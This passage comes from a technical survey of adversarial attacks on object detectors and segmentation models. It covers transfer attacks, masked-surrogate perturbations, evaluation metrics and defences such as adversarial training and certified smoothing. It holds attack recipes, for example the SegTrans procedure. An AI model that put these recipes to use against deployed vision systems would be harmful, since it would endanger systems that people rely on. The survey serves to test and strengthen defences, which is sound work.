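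As with the attacks on region proposals, a shared backbone explains transfer better than a shared detector type does. Ding and colleagues computed TOG perturbations on VFNet, a convolutional detector with a ResNet-50 backbone, and added momentum and random resizing to improve transfer. DETR, a transformer-based detector that also uses ResNet-50, fell from 62.3% to 4.6%. YOLOX, a convolutional detector with a different backbone, fell only from 71.7% to 40.5%.

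The tests by Nguyen and colleagues also suggest a factor other than transformers. They computed EBAD perturbations at 10/255 with RetinaNet as the queried victim, then tested the images on other detectors. The table shows the percentage of mAP lost, with random noise of the same maximum size for comparison.

| Detector | Type | Random noise | Two surrogates | Four surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
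| Libra R-CNN, ResNet-50 | Convolutional | 5.2 | 19.8 | 27.6 |
| FCOS, ResNet-101 | Convolutional | 4.8 | 14.7 | 24.3 |
| DETR, ResNet-50 | Transformer, convolutional backbone | 5.5 | 16.6 | 25.5 |
| RTMDet-X | Convolutional, newer | 3.8 | 7.5 | 9.8 |
| Grounding DINO, Swin-T | Transformer, newer | 2.9 | 5.8 | 9.1 |
| Grounding DINO, Swin-B | Transformer, newer | 2.5 | 4.1 | 6.1 |

DETR lost about as much as the older convolutional detectors, and RTMDet-X lost little more than the smaller Grounding DINO. Newer detectors differ in training data and methods as well as architecture, so the cause can't be determined from the table. The averages also mask larger losses on some objects. When the attack used four surrogates, Grounding DINO with the Swin-B backbone lost 14.2% on small objects but only 3.5% on large ones.

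A low transfer figure can also mean that the attack is weak on every model. In a smaller test by Nguyen and colleagues, EBAD removed only 8.0% of DETR's mAP even when DETR was its own surrogate, and 7.9% on average with other surrogates. Changing the surrogate made almost no difference because the attack was already weak against DETR.

A tester could separate the effects of DINO's backbone and its transformer layers by running OSFD against DINO with both ResNet-50 and Swin-L, using surrogates with each backbone. Until someone does, a tester assessing a Swin-based detector should include a Swin-based surrogate.

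### SegTrans hides most of the image from the surrogate

Transfer between segmentation models has an additional obstacle, because each model uses the surroundings of a pixel in its own way. A perturbation that exploits one surrogate's use of context may not suit another model. Song, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *SegTrans*, therefore compute the perturbation on fragments of the image:

1. Divide the image into 16 cells.
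2. Keep a square of 32×32 pixels at a random place in each cell and set everything else to black.
3. Repeat this to get five different masked images.
4. Add up the surrogate's cross-entropy over the five images and change the perturbation to raise it.
5. Choose new squares and repeat, for ten iterations in all.

The quantity to maximise is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{5} L_{CE}\left(f((x+\delta)\odot m_j), y\right)$$

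where $f$ is the surrogate, $y$ is the correct segmentation and $m_j$ is the mask that keeps the squares. The surrogate never receives the whole scene, so the perturbation cannot depend on how that model connects distant objects. The final perturbation goes on the complete image.

Song and colleagues tested four convolutional architectures with a perturbation limit of 8/255. With FCN as the surrogate and DeepLabV3+ as the target, SegTrans reduced mIoU on PASCAL VOC from 75.6% to 13.0%, while EBAD reduced it to 25.7% and PGD to 37.7%. Averaged over 12 comparisons, SegTrans lowered mIoU by 8.55 points more than EBAD. It also processed nearly twice as many images per second.

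Part of that lead may come from larger changes to the image. The attacks were allowed the same maximum change, but the peak signal-to-noise ratio was about 30.6 decibels for SegTrans and 37.8 for EBAD, so SegTrans's root-mean-square change was about 2.3 times as large. MI-FGSM and A-FGSM, two other attacks tested, were closer to SegTrans at about 32 decibels. SegTrans still beat the better of the two in all 12 comparisons, by 0.4 to 15.9 points.

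The backbone also affects how well the attack transfers. Perturbations computed on an FCN with ResNet-50 reduced PSPNet's mIoU to 1.7% when PSPNet had the same backbone, to 13.9% with ResNet-101 and to 16.4% with MobileNet. Song and colleagues did not test any transformer, so their results do not show whether SegTrans would work on a model such as SegFormer.

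## Measuring the damage and checking the attack

A model's score on the same attacked images can look reassuring or alarming depending on the measure, so testers have to choose a measure that matches the attacker's goal. They also have to check that the attack itself worked, because a weak or badly run attack can make a fragile model look robust.

### Separating lost boxes from wrong labels

A detector's mAP mixes missed objects, false boxes and wrong labels. Winter and colleagues add two measures to tell them apart. Class-blind localisation precision (APloc) is average precision with all classes merged into one, so a box that overlaps a real object well enough counts as correct whatever its label. The classification success ratio (CSR) is the share of real objects that the detector both finds and labels correctly:

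$$\mathrm{CSR} = \frac{\sum_{c} TP_c}{N_{GT}}$$

Here $TP_c$ is the number of objects of class $c$ that the detector finds and labels correctly, and $N_{GT}$ is the number of real objects. If several boxes fit the same object, only the most confident one counts.

Suppose the test images contain ten pedestrians and nothing else, and the detector finds them all. The table shows how each measure changes under different attacks.

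| What the attack does | mAP | APloc | CSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Relabels six pedestrians as cars | 40% | 100% | 40% |
| Removes six pedestrians | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Adds 40 separate false pedestrians that outrank the real ones | 20% | 20% | 100% |
| Adds 40 separate false pedestrians that rank below the real ones | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The 20% figure depends on how the software computes average precision. With the false boxes ranked first, precision rises from 1/41 at the first real pedestrian to 10/50 at the last. The usual interpolation therefore assigns 20% to every recall level. Without interpolation, average precision would be 11.7%.

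In the example, CSR depends on localisation failures, although Winter and colleagues describe it as independent of them. Removing six pedestrians lowers CSR as much as relabelling them, because missing objects stay in the denominator. Dividing by the number of objects the detector locates would fix this, giving 100% after the removal and 40% after the relabelling. The 40 low-ranked phantoms do not affect any of the three measures, so a tester who cares about phantoms still has to count them.

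On real images, the extra measures distinguish attacks that result in similar mAP. The next table shows Winter and colleagues' results for YOLOv3 on PASCAL VOC.

| Attack | mAP | APloc | CSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.8% | 79.6% | 85.8% |
| CAA, ε = 30 | 6.0% | 38.1% | 27.6% |
| OSFD | 6.6% | 5.2% | 25.6% |
| EBAD, ε = 30 | 19.3% | 64.1% | 42.0% |
| Phantom Sponges | 63.7% | 71.6% | 76.0% |

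CAA and OSFD leave almost the same mAP, but APloc is seven times as high under CAA. Under OSFD, the detector still finds and correctly labels about a quarter of the objects. If it produced no false or duplicate boxes, APloc would also be at least about 25%, so such boxes must be responsible for much of the drop to 5.2%. (For FCOS and Mask R-CNN, the paper prints identical APloc and CSR figures throughout, although their mAP figures differ. One of the two rows is probably a copying error.)

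### Success rates differ from paper to paper

Many papers report an attack success rate instead, and each defines success to suit its own attack. EBAD succeeds on an image if the chosen object gets the attacker's label in a box with an IoU above 0.3. ASC succeeds if no box on the object has both an IoU above 0.5 and a confidence above a detector-specific threshold. ShiftAttack succeeds on an object if no correct box remains but there is a misplaced box with the right label.

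Suppose an image contains five pedestrians and an attack hides four of them. Xu and colleagues' vanishing test would count this as a success, because at least one person disappeared. It would count as a failure for DPAttack, a patch attack that Nguyen and colleagues describe, which succeeds only if every box in the image disappears. Nguyen and colleagues also describe two versions of the "blind degree". The image-level version is the share of images in which the detector still finds at least one object, so this image would count the same as before the attack. The instance-level version is the average number of objects found per image, and this image's count would fall from five to one.

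The term "false positive rate" is just as ambiguous. Winter and colleagues divide the number of false boxes by the number of all predicted boxes, so 10 correctly detected pedestrians and 40 false boxes give a rate of 80%. Nguyen and colleagues divide by all negatives, including objects that are neither present nor detected. An image has no definite number of such objects, so computing this rate requires further assumptions.

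### Large objects dominate the usual segmentation score

Pixel accuracy favours common classes. The usual mIoU gives every class the same weight, but within a class it adds up pixels over the whole dataset, so large objects dominate. Wang, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Evaluation Metrics for Semantic Segmentation*, recommend also computing a score for each image. For class $c$, the two versions are

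$$\mathrm{IoU}_c = \frac{\sum_i a_{i,c}}{\sum_i u_{i,c}}, \qquad \mathrm{IoU}_{i,c} = \frac{a_{i,c}}{u_{i,c}}$$

where $a_{i,c}$ is the number of pixels in image $i$ that the model correctly labels as class $c$, and $u_{i,c}$ is the number that belong to the class, receive its label, or both. Per-image mIoU averages the right-hand scores over the classes in each image, and then over the images.

Suppose an attack erases a bird that covers 1,000 pixels in one photograph and leaves intact a bird that covers 90,000 pixels in another. Over the dataset, the IoU for birds is 90,000/91,000, or 98.9%, but the average of the two images' IoUs is 50%. Street scenes have the same imbalance. In one Cityscapes image, the side mirror of a nearby car covers about 2,000 pixels, twice as many as an entire car in another image.

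Halmosi and colleagues found this bias in an adversarially trained UPerNet for PASCAL VOC. On clean images, the model scored 72.1% over the dataset and 74.1% per image. Under attack, it scored 32.8% over the dataset but only 13.2% per image. In their examples of predicted maps, the attacks deleted small birds completely but left much of a large bird, which may explain the gap.

Per-image scores also need a rule for classes that the model predicts but that aren't in the image. Wang and colleagues leave such a class out of the average if the task has several classes. For example, in an image that is 90% background and 10% bird, an attack might make the model label 5% of the image as "cow" instead of background. Background then has an IoU of 94.4% and the bird 100%, for an average of 97.2%. Counting the false cow as a class with an IoU of zero would lower the average to 64.8%. The choice has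 little effect on the score for an attack that erases objects, but a tester looking for phantom objects should count the zero.

Slight errors at an object's edges also lower IoU more for small objects than for large ones, as *Boundary IoU* (2021) explains. If the prediction misses a one-pixel strip along every side of a square object, the IoU is 0.98 for a square 200 pixels wide and 0.81 for one 20 pixels wide. A low per-image score therefore does not prove that objects vanished, so a tester should look at some of the maps.

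The average can also hide the worst failures. Wang and colleagues propose averaging only the lowest-scoring 1% or 5% of images for each class. On PASCAL Context, all 15 of their models scored 0% on the worst 1% even without an attack, so a score of 0% under attack is evidence of damage only if the clean images scored higher.

### Counting the background

About three quarters of PASCAL VOC's pixels are background, so a model under attack can keep a respectable accuracy by labelling only the background correctly. Halmosi and colleagues found that a PSPNet trained entirely on images attacked with SegPGD labelled 46.2% of all pixels correctly under attack, but only 9.1% of the pixels that belonged to objects.

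Leaving the background out creates the opposite problem, because a false object predicted in an empty area then doesn't lower pixel accuracy. Croce and colleagues argue that a model has to be robust at every pixel, since an attacker would attack the background too, so they include the background as an ordinary class in training and testing. This choice alone can shift a score by several points. One of their ordinary ADE20K models had a clean accuracy of 80.2% without the background class and 75.5% with it. Reporting results both with and without the background avoids both problems.

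### Keeping the worst result for each image

An attacker can try several attacks on each image and use whichever works best, so a fair test does the same. Suppose attack A leaves 10% of the pixels correct in one image and 90% in another, while attack B does the reverse. Each attack alone leaves an average of 50% correct, but using the stronger attack on each image leaves 10% correct in both.

Nguyen and colleagues list the mean over several attacks as an alternative to the worst case, but adding weak attacks to a mean makes a model look more robust. In Halmosi and colleagues' tests, an adversarially trained DeepLabV3 had a per-image mIoU of 33.4% on clean Cityscapes images. The strongest of ten attacks reduced this to 17.2%, and taking the worst result for each image reduced it to 15.9%. The mean of the ten scores is 24.7%, partly because two versions of DAG did no damage.

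The Segmentation Ensemble Attack (SEA), from Croce and colleagues, turns this into a standard procedure. It attacks every image three times, for 300 steps each, once with the Jensen–Shannon loss and once with each of the two versions of masked cross-entropy. When measuring pixel accuracy, it keeps the lowest result for each image.

For mIoU over the dataset, the most damaging choice for one image depends on the results for all the others. Testing every combination would take far too long, so SEA searches step by step:

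1. Find the attack that gives the lowest mIoU when used on every image, and start with its results.
2. Go through the images in random order. For each one, switch to another attack's result if that lowers the mIoU of the whole dataset.
3. Repeat with a new order until no switch helps, which usually takes 5 to 10 rounds.

The search needs only the stored counts of correct, false and missed pixels, so it adds almost no computing time, but it can miss the worst possible combination. On an adversarially trained UPerNet for VOC at 12/255, the best single attacks reduced accuracy to 31.5% and mIoU to 6.7%, while SEA reduced them to 28.1% and 5.5%. SEA's two figures come from different selections of attacked images, so they do not describe a single attack that achieves both.

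Results labelled "SEA" should also include the version used. Halmosi and colleagues used an earlier version with four losses, two of which Croce and colleagues later dropped. Detection has no equally established ensemble, though the same search could work for mAP. It would take longer because every switch changes the ranking of boxes across the dataset.

### How large is the perturbation?

The stated ε is not a reliable measure of how much an attack changed the image. CAA applies its ε to each step, and at ε = 10 the largest change in each finished image averaged 43.5. It is safest to ignore the stated ε and measure the change in the finished image.

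Even a correctly measured maximum says little about what a person would notice, because it ignores how many pixels changed and where. Winter and colleagues therefore also use two perceptual measures. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the brightness, contrast and structure of images $x$ and $x'$. In its simplest form, it is

$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{2mm'+k_1}{m^2+m'^2+k_1} \cdot \frac{2ss'+k_2}{s^2+s'^2+k_2} \cdot \frac{q+k_3}{ss'+k_3}$$

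where $m$ and $m'$ are the mean pixel values of the two images, $s$ and $s'$ are their standard deviations, $q$ is their covariance, and the $k$ values are constants. Identical images score 1. Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) runs both images through a classification network and measures the distance between their internal features, so identical images score 0.

The table gives averages for VOC images, with pixel values from 0 to 255.

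| Attack | Largest change | L2 distance | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBAD, ε = 10 | 10 | 4,224 | 0.86 | 0.11 |
| CAA, ε = 10 | 43.5 | 4,797 | 0.84 | 0.13 |
| OSFD, ε = 5 | 7 | 8,256 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| Phantom Sponges | 90 | 9,746 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| CAA, ε = 30 | 56.1 | 9,464 | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| EBAD, ε = 30 | 30 | 12,339 | 0.53 | 0.40 |

(The paper also gives OSFD's LPIPS as 0.20.)

OSFD has the smallest maximum change, yet it looks worse than EBAD at ε = 10. Winter and colleagues treat this as their most compelling evidence against judging visibility by the maximum change. But they measured OSFD's maximum change at the size the attack works at, and the other values after resizing the images back. VOC images have at most 500×500 pixels, so changes of up to 7 could produce an L2 distance of at most about 6,060. The reported distance is 8,256, so resizing must have added some of the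 difference. CAA and EBAD at ε = 10 make a cleaner comparison. Their maximum changes differ by a factor of four, but their images look almost equally close to the original.

In Winter and colleagues' experience, changes with an LPIPS below 0.2 are hard to see and those above 0.3 leave visible artefacts, though they did not test this on viewers. LPIPS also varies widely between images. For CAA at ε = 30, the mean was 0.31 and the standard deviation 0.13, so some images can look clean while others are obviously damaged.

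### Checking the attack itself

Random noise is the simplest control. If noise of the same size does as much damage as the attack, the model is merely sensitive to poor image quality. In Jayasundara and colleagues' tests, noise barely affected DETR. The noise should match the perturbation's actual size. Noise drawn uniformly from −ε to ε has a root-mean-square size of only 0.58ε, whereas PGD pushes many values to the limit, so setting each value to +ε or −ε at random is a stricter control.

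The attack also needs enough steps. Croce and colleagues found that SEA became substantially stronger between 50 and 300 steps but hardly changed after that. Another model may need more, so a tester should keep doubling the number of steps until the score stops falling. It is also useful to raise the budget, because if the score stays well above zero even when the attacker is allowed to change the image beyond recognition, the attack is probably not working properly.

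Some defences make gradients useless to an attacker without making the model robust, so attacks that rely on gradients fail. SEA uses only gradient-based attacks, so Croce and colleagues also tried perturbations computed on other models. On an adversarially trained Segmenter, a transformer model for ADE20K, the strongest transferred perturbation at 8/255 reduced accuracy to 63.1%, while SEA reduced it to 33.3%. If the transferred perturbation had reduced accuracy more than SEA did, SEA's white-box result would have been unreliable.

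An attacker who uploads a file has to save it first, which rounds the pixel values. The tester should therefore save the image in a lossless 8-bit format, load it again and repeat the measurement.

Resizing can weaken an attack far more. In Winter and colleagues' test of AFOG on DETR, resizing the attacked images to their original dimensions raised mAP from 13.23% to 66.56%. The first figure applies to an attacker who can alter the image just before it enters the network, while one who submits a file of the original size gets a result closer to the second. An attacker who knows about the resizing can include it when computing the gradient, so the 66.56% is not evidence that resizing protects DETR.

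Finally, a perturbation may work on only one copy of a model. Winter and colleagues computed TOG perturbations on the YOLOv3 model in TOG's code and tested them on the one in MMDetection.

| TOG attack | mAP on TOG's YOLOv3 | mAP on MMDetection's YOLOv3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.72% | 75.84% |
| Untargeted | 1.88% | 59.47% |
| Vanishing | 17.22% | 66.87% |
| Fabrication | 37.09% | 68.15% |
| Mislabelling, most likely class | 20.53% | 70.24% |
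| Mislabelling, least likely class | 16.44% | 69.68% |

Winter and colleagues did not isolate the cause, which could be the weights, the training data or how each version prepares its images. Anyone who tests a deployed YOLOv3 with perturbations made on a downloaded one may therefore be measuring transfer without knowing it. To avoid this, they have to run the attack on the deployed copy, with the same weights and image preparation. Even on TOG's own YOLOv3, the vanishing attack left 17.22%, whereas Chow and colleagues had reported 0.32% for a YOLOv3 on VOC. Before using a published attack on a new model, a tester should try to reproduce the published result on the original model.

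## Testing a defence

Most defences for detectors and segmentation models rely on adversarial training, which trains the model on perturbed images. Several published models that seemed robust lost nearly all their accuracy when other researchers tested them with stronger attacks.

At each training step, the developer attacks the current model and then adjusts its weights $\theta$ to lower the loss on the attacked images:

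$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The inner maximisation is usually PGD with a few steps. It has to run again whenever the weights change, because a perturbation computed on the old weights may no longer fool the updated model. With $k$ attack steps, training takes about $k+1$ times as much compute as usual, so developers have a reason to keep $k$ small. In segmentation, where the attack has to change the predicted class of thousands of pixels, a few steps may produce perturbations too weak to make the model much more robust.

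### Segmentation models that only seemed robust

DDC-AT (dynamic divide-and-conquer adversarial training, 2021) was the first thorough attempt to train robust segmentation models. It adds branches to the network during training and fills half of each batch with perturbed images. A PSPNet trained this way labels 92.8% of PASCAL VOC pixels correctly on clean images. When Croce and colleagues attacked it with SEA, their ensemble of three attacks, its accuracy fell to 0.2% at a perturbation budget of 2/255 and to 0.0% at 8/255. CosPGD alone left 7.1% accuracy at 2/255, which could be mistaken for slight robustness.

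Halmosi and colleagues found that this failure was common among the 22 models they tested with their ten attacks at 8/255. The table shows their PSPNet results, with the clean score before the slash and the attacked score after it.

| Training | VOC accuracy | VOC mIoU | Cityscapes accuracy | Cityscapes mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.9 / 0.0 | 68.9 / 0.0 | 93.1 / 0.0 | 66.3 / 0.0 |
| DDC-AT, half perturbed | 91.4 / 0.0 | 67.5 / 0.0 | 92.8 / 0.0 | 63.9 / 0.0 |
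| PGD, half perturbed | 91.2 / 0.5 | 66.7 / 0.1 | 92.5 / 0.0 | 61.9 / 0.0 |
| SegPGD, half perturbed | 88.2 / 0.2 | 51.6 / 0.0 | 91.8 / 0.0 | 59.7 / 0.0 |
| PGD, all perturbed | 79.3 / 39.3 | 24.3 / 5.4 | 83.8 / 51.5 | 32.7 / 16.4 |
| SegPGD, all perturbed | 79.1 / 46.2 | 23.3 / 5.9 | 83.3 / 69.8 | 31.2 / 20.3 |

Training on batches of half clean and half perturbed images gave almost no robustness. Training only on perturbed images gave some, but on VOC it cut the mIoU on clean images by about two thirds, and most of the pixels that stayed correct under attack were background.

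A high clean score can be a warning sign. Robust classifiers usually lose some clean accuracy, so Halmosi and colleagues were suspicious of segmentation models that seemed to gain robustness with almost no such loss.

### Starting from a robust backbone

Training can also fail without clean images in the batch. Croce and colleagues trained only on perturbed images, and their model still failed when they used two attack steps and 50 epochs (passes through the training data).

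Their remedy, PIR-AT, starts from a backbone that has already had adversarial training on ImageNet, then continues adversarial training on the segmentation task. Developers normally start from a backbone trained to classify ordinary ImageNet photographs. The table compares the two starting points for a UPerNet with a ConvNeXt-T backbone on VOC. All the models were trained at a budget of 4/255, and the attacked scores come from SEA.

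| Starting backbone | Attack steps | Epochs | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at 4/255 | Accuracy at 8/255 | mIoU at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 50 | 93.4 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Robust | 2 | 50 | 92.9 | 86.7 | 50.2 | 21.0 |
| Ordinary | 2 | 300 | 93.1 | 86.5 | 44.1 | 16.6 |
| Ordinary | 5 | 50 | 91.9 | 86.7 | 65.3 | 28.2 |
| Robust | 5 | 50 | 92.7 | 88.6 | 71.7 | 34.6 |
| Ordinary | 5 | 300 | 92.8 | 88.6 | 71.5 | 35.1 |

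The robust backbone mainly saves time here. With five attack steps, an ordinary backbone reaches almost the same accuracy after six times as many epochs. (The comparison leaves out the cost of training the robust classifier, but developers can download one.)

PIR-AT's results depend heavily on the model and dataset. A PSPNet trained with PIR-AT kept 50.6% accuracy on VOC at 8/255, compared with 71.7% for the UPerNet. On ADE20K, which has 150 classes, the same type of UPerNet kept 26.4% accuracy and an mIoU of only 4.9%.

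Halmosi and colleagues argue that PIR-AT protects mainly large objects. The UPerNet that scored much lower per image than over the whole dataset was a PIR-AT model, whereas their other models that kept some robustness scored higher per image. The training loss may favour large objects because it counts every pixel equally and a large object has far more pixels. But Halmosi and colleagues did not measure accuracy by object size, and the PIR-AT model still labelled 53.0% of object pixels correctly under attack, compared with 9.1% for the PSPNet trained entirely on SegPGD images.

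### Why the EroSeg-AT figures need a stronger test

Song and colleagues use their EroSeg attack for adversarial training, in a method called EroSeg-AT. It adds the loss on clean images to the loss on perturbed ones. A DeepLabV3 trained with seven attack steps had an mIoU of 71.5% on clean VOC images, 39.9% after 10 steps of PGD at 8/255 and 26.6% after 20. It did slightly better than models trained with four other attacks.

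When doubling the number of steps removes a third of the remaining score, the attack has probably not converged. The other test attack, Carlini–Wagner, was weaker still and left 54.6%. Song and colleagues did not test the trained models with EroSeg itself, although they had shown that it does more damage than PGD at every step count they tried.

Results for SegPGD training suggest how far EroSeg-AT's score could fall. Song and colleagues' DeepLabV3, trained with three-step SegPGD, kept an mIoU of 20.5% under 20 steps of PGD. Halmosi and colleagues' DeepLabV3, trained with SegPGD on half-clean batches, kept 0.01% under their ten attacks. The two models are not identical, but the gap justifies running SEA on EroSeg-AT before relying on it.

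### Adversarial training for detectors

A detector's total loss combines a class loss and a box loss, whose gradients can point in different directions. A perturbation that raises the total loss may therefore be a poor attack on either part. Zhang and Wang's 2019 method computes one perturbation from the class loss and another from the box loss, then trains on whichever raises the total loss more.

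Lébé and colleagues trained SSD this way with an L2 budget of 1 and tested it at 5. Spread evenly over a 300×300 image, a perturbation of 5 would change each value by about 2.5/255. Clean mAP on VOC was 64.1%, compared with 78.7% for an ordinary SSD. Under six attacks, the defended model kept between 15.1% and 38.4%, while the ordinary one never kept more than 1.7%. A version closer to the original recipe, with batch normalisation, scored only 46.6% on clean images.

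RobustDet (2022) tries to avoid the loss of clean accuracy by using different filters for clean and attacked images. A small network, the discriminator, estimates whether the image is adversarial. Its output sets the weights $\pi_i$ that mix $M$ versions of each convolution filter:

$$\theta = \sum_{i=1}^{M} \pi_i \theta_i$$

*Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Monteuuis and Petit, 2026) applied RobustDet's filters to Faster R-CNN on driving images from BDD100K. Under 40 steps of PGD at 16/255, the modified detector's mAP was 6.2%, compared with 0.18% for the ordinary detector. However, the filters lowered mAP on clean images from 30.2% to 19.8%. RobustDet was designed for SSD, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that better training settings might help.

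An attacker can also target the discriminator. A perturbation that makes it classify an attacked image as clean would select the filters meant for clean images, so a tester should try to fool the discriminator and the detector together. Winter and colleagues cite work by Li, Chen and Hu (2025) suggesting that the discriminator helps mainly against strong perturbations. Li, Chen and Hu also found that starting from an adversarially trained backbone makes detectors considerably more robust without changing their design, much as PIR-AT does for segmentation.

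### Old perturbations on a new detector

Winter and colleagues tested whether training on a mixture of attacks protects a detector better than training on a single attack. They fine-tuned YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN on VOC images perturbed with CAA, EBAD, OSFD and Phantom Sponges. The table gives YOLOv3's mAP.

| Fine-tuned on | Clean | CAA, ε = 10 | CAA, ε = 30 | EBAD, ε = 50 | OSFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
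| Nothing | 75.8 | 12.3 | 6.0 | 18.1 | 6.6 |
| Clean images | 75.8 | 28.0 | 17.1 | 28.1 | 8.3 |
| EBAD, ε = 50 | 68.7 | 69.4 | 66.8 | 66.0 | 49.4 |
| OSFD | 73.5 | 73.9 | 65.1 | 53.5 | 69.1 |
| 75% OSFD, 25% EBAD | 73.0 | 73.7 | 69.6 | 64.8 | 68.9 |

The mixture loses less than three points of clean mAP and does well against every attack, including CAA, which it was not trained on.

These figures probably overstate the robustness, because the test perturbations seem to come from the original YOLOv3. Winter and colleagues computed perturbations on the detector they wanted to defend, but do not report computing new ones after fine-tuning it. The detector trained on the mixture also scores higher under the weaker CAA attack (73.7%) than on clean images (73.0%), which should not happen if the attack was computed on that detector.

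The second row supports the same conclusion. Fine-tuning on clean images is not a defence, yet it more than doubled the score under both versions of CAA and raised mAP from 22.0% to 48.7% under EBAD at ε = 10. Winter and colleagues attribute this to the detector, which had been trained on COCO, fitting the VOC test images better after fine-tuning. But mAP on clean images stayed at 75.8%. A simpler explanation is that fine-tuning changed the weights, so perturbations made for the old weights worked less well.

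The experiment therefore measures how well perturbations transfer from the public YOLOv3 to a fine-tuned copy. This is useful to a company that expects attackers to have only the public version, but it does not show what happens when an attacker has the fine-tuned weights.

The same caution applies to the comparison between training sets. Training on OSFD protected the detector against CAA and EBAD better than training on either of those protected it against OSFD. Replacing three quarters of the CAA training images with clean ones cut mAP under OSFD from 53.0% to 23.0%. Winter and colleagues recommend training on attacked images only, which agrees with the segmentation results. It is unknown whether the mixture would still perform better against newly computed perturbations.

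### What a certified defence guarantees

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within a stated limit can change a particular output. It removes the worry that the test attack was too weak, but only for that limit and that output.

Randomised smoothing gets such proofs by running the model on many copies of the image, each with different Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. Suppose some event happens in a fraction $p$ of the noisy copies. If an attacker adds a perturbation with an L2 size of at most $\epsilon$, that fraction can rise to at most

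$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) + \frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This holds for any model.

Median smoothing, which Chiang and colleagues introduced in 2020, reports the median of each box coordinate over the noisy copies. If $\sigma = 0.25$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$ on a scale from 0 to 1, then $\epsilon/\sigma = 0.4$. For example, the right edge of a pedestrian's box might have its median at pixel 200 and lie to the left of pixel 197 in 34.5% of the copies. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.345)$ is about −0.4, the attacker can raise that share to at most $\Phi(0)$, or 50%, so the median cannot move to the left of pixel 197. If the edge lies to the right of pixel 203 in another 34.5% of the copies, the median cannot move past that pixel either.

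If an attack can move each edge of a 100×100 box by at most 3 pixels, the IoU between the clean and attacked boxes is lowest when the box shrinks to 94×94. The IoU is therefore at least $94^2/100^2$, or about 0.88.

According to Lébé and colleagues, smoothing covers both box coordinates and classes, but Chiang and colleagues ran the detector 2,000 times for each smoothed detection. At 10 milliseconds a run, that takes 20 seconds per image. The boxes also have to be matched across noisy copies of the image, which is harder in a crowd than with one pedestrian.

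**Pixels.** In segmentation, the smoothed model gives each pixel its most common class over the noisy copies. If that class has probability $p$, the label is safe against any perturbation with an L2 size below

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

The tester has to estimate $p$ from a limited number of copies and allow for sampling error. If all 100 copies agree, $p$ is at least $\alpha^{1/100}$, with a risk of $\alpha$ that this bound is wrong. For $\alpha = 0.001$ the bound is 0.933, which gives $R = 1.50\sigma$.

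A risk of 0.001 is fine for one pixel, but across 250,000 pixels it could produce 250 false certificates in a single image. The Bonferroni correction divides the allowed risk by the number of pixels, leaving $4 \times 10^{-9}$ for each. This lowers the bound on $p$ to 0.824 and $R$ to $0.93\sigma$, reducing the radius by more than a third. Holm's version is less strict because it starts with the most certain pixels and relaxes the requirement as they pass. The smoothed model gives no label to pixels that fail, so a certified score is hard to judge without knowing what share of pixels failed.

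This certificate treats each pixel separately, so the collective bound of Schuchardt and colleagues can prove more.

The L2 limit is the main weakness for both tasks. With $\sigma = 0.25$, the corrected pixel radius is 0.23. A perturbation that changes every value of a 500×500 colour image by 8/255 has an L2 size of 27, more than 100 times as large, so such a certificate does not establish robustness at 8/255. Lébé and colleagues describe one detector with a certificate for L-infinity perturbations, a modified YOLOv2 that finds runways in crops of 128×128 pixels. Such proofs do not yet extend to large detectors.

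### LipSSD limits sensitivity without a certificate

Another way to bound the effect of a perturbation is to build the limit into the network. A function $g$ has Lipschitz constant $K$ if

$$\|g(x+\delta) - g(x)\|_2 \le K\|\delta\|_2$$

The Lipschitz constants of successive layers multiply, so a network whose layers all have a constant of 1 cannot amplify a perturbation. If such a network produces the class scores, a perturbation with an L2 size of 3 can reduce the true class's lead over another class by at most $3\sqrt{2}$, or about 4.2.

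LipSSD, which Lébé and colleagues published in July 2026, applies this to SSD. They constrain the backbone and the part that scores classes, apart from one pooling layer that raises the bound threefold. They leave the part that predicts box coordinates unconstrained, because it is unclear how well constrained networks can predict them, and they do not change the confidence threshold or NMS. The bound therefore covers the class scores of a given candidate box, but not the final list of boxes. They do not present LipSSD as a certified detector, so its robustness has to be tested with attacks.

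On VOC, LipSSD scored between 16.6% and 52.0% mAP under six attacks with an L2 budget of 3, but only 56.6% on clean images. SLipSSD, a looser version, scored between 7.0% and 40.0% under attack and 65.1% on clean images. The next table adds Zhang and Wang's adversarial training and raises the budget to 5.

| Attack | SSD, adversarial training | SLipSSD | SLipSSD, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
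| None | 64.1 | 65.1 | 61.2 |
| PGD, class loss | 16.8 | 2.7 | 13.2 |
| PGD, box loss | 33.3 | 7.2 | 31.9 |
| DAG | 15.1 | 0.7 | 20.3 |
| TOG fabrication | 32.6 | 8.3 | 36.2 |
| TOG vanishing | 33.1 | 7.3 | 34.7 |
| TOG mislabelling | 38.4 | 13.6 | 53.7 |

Lébé and colleagues emphasise that the combination improves mAP by up to 15 points on attacks absent from training, a gain measured under mislabelling. An attacker who wants to lower mAP would choose the most damaging attack for each model, and under those attacks the combination does slightly worse, with an mAP of 13.2% against 15.1%.

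SLipSSD did better on KITTI driving images, where its clean mAP was 80.0%, compared with 79.8% for the ordinary SSD. Under the strongest of the six attacks, its mAP fell to 53.8%, while the ordinary SSD's fell to 20.9%. But the attacks had an L2 budget of 1 on 1024×1024 images, which is only about 0.14/255 per colour value if spread evenly.

### Can an attacker satisfy a consistency check?

Some defences leave the model as it is and try to recognise attacked images. Chen and colleagues run an object detector and an instance segmentation model on the same image and compare the results. A box and a mask agree if they have the same label and an IoU above 0.5. With $A$ agreeing pairs, $N_{det}$ boxes and $N_{seg}$ masks, their score simplifies to

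$$C = \frac{2A}{N_{det} + N_{seg}}$$

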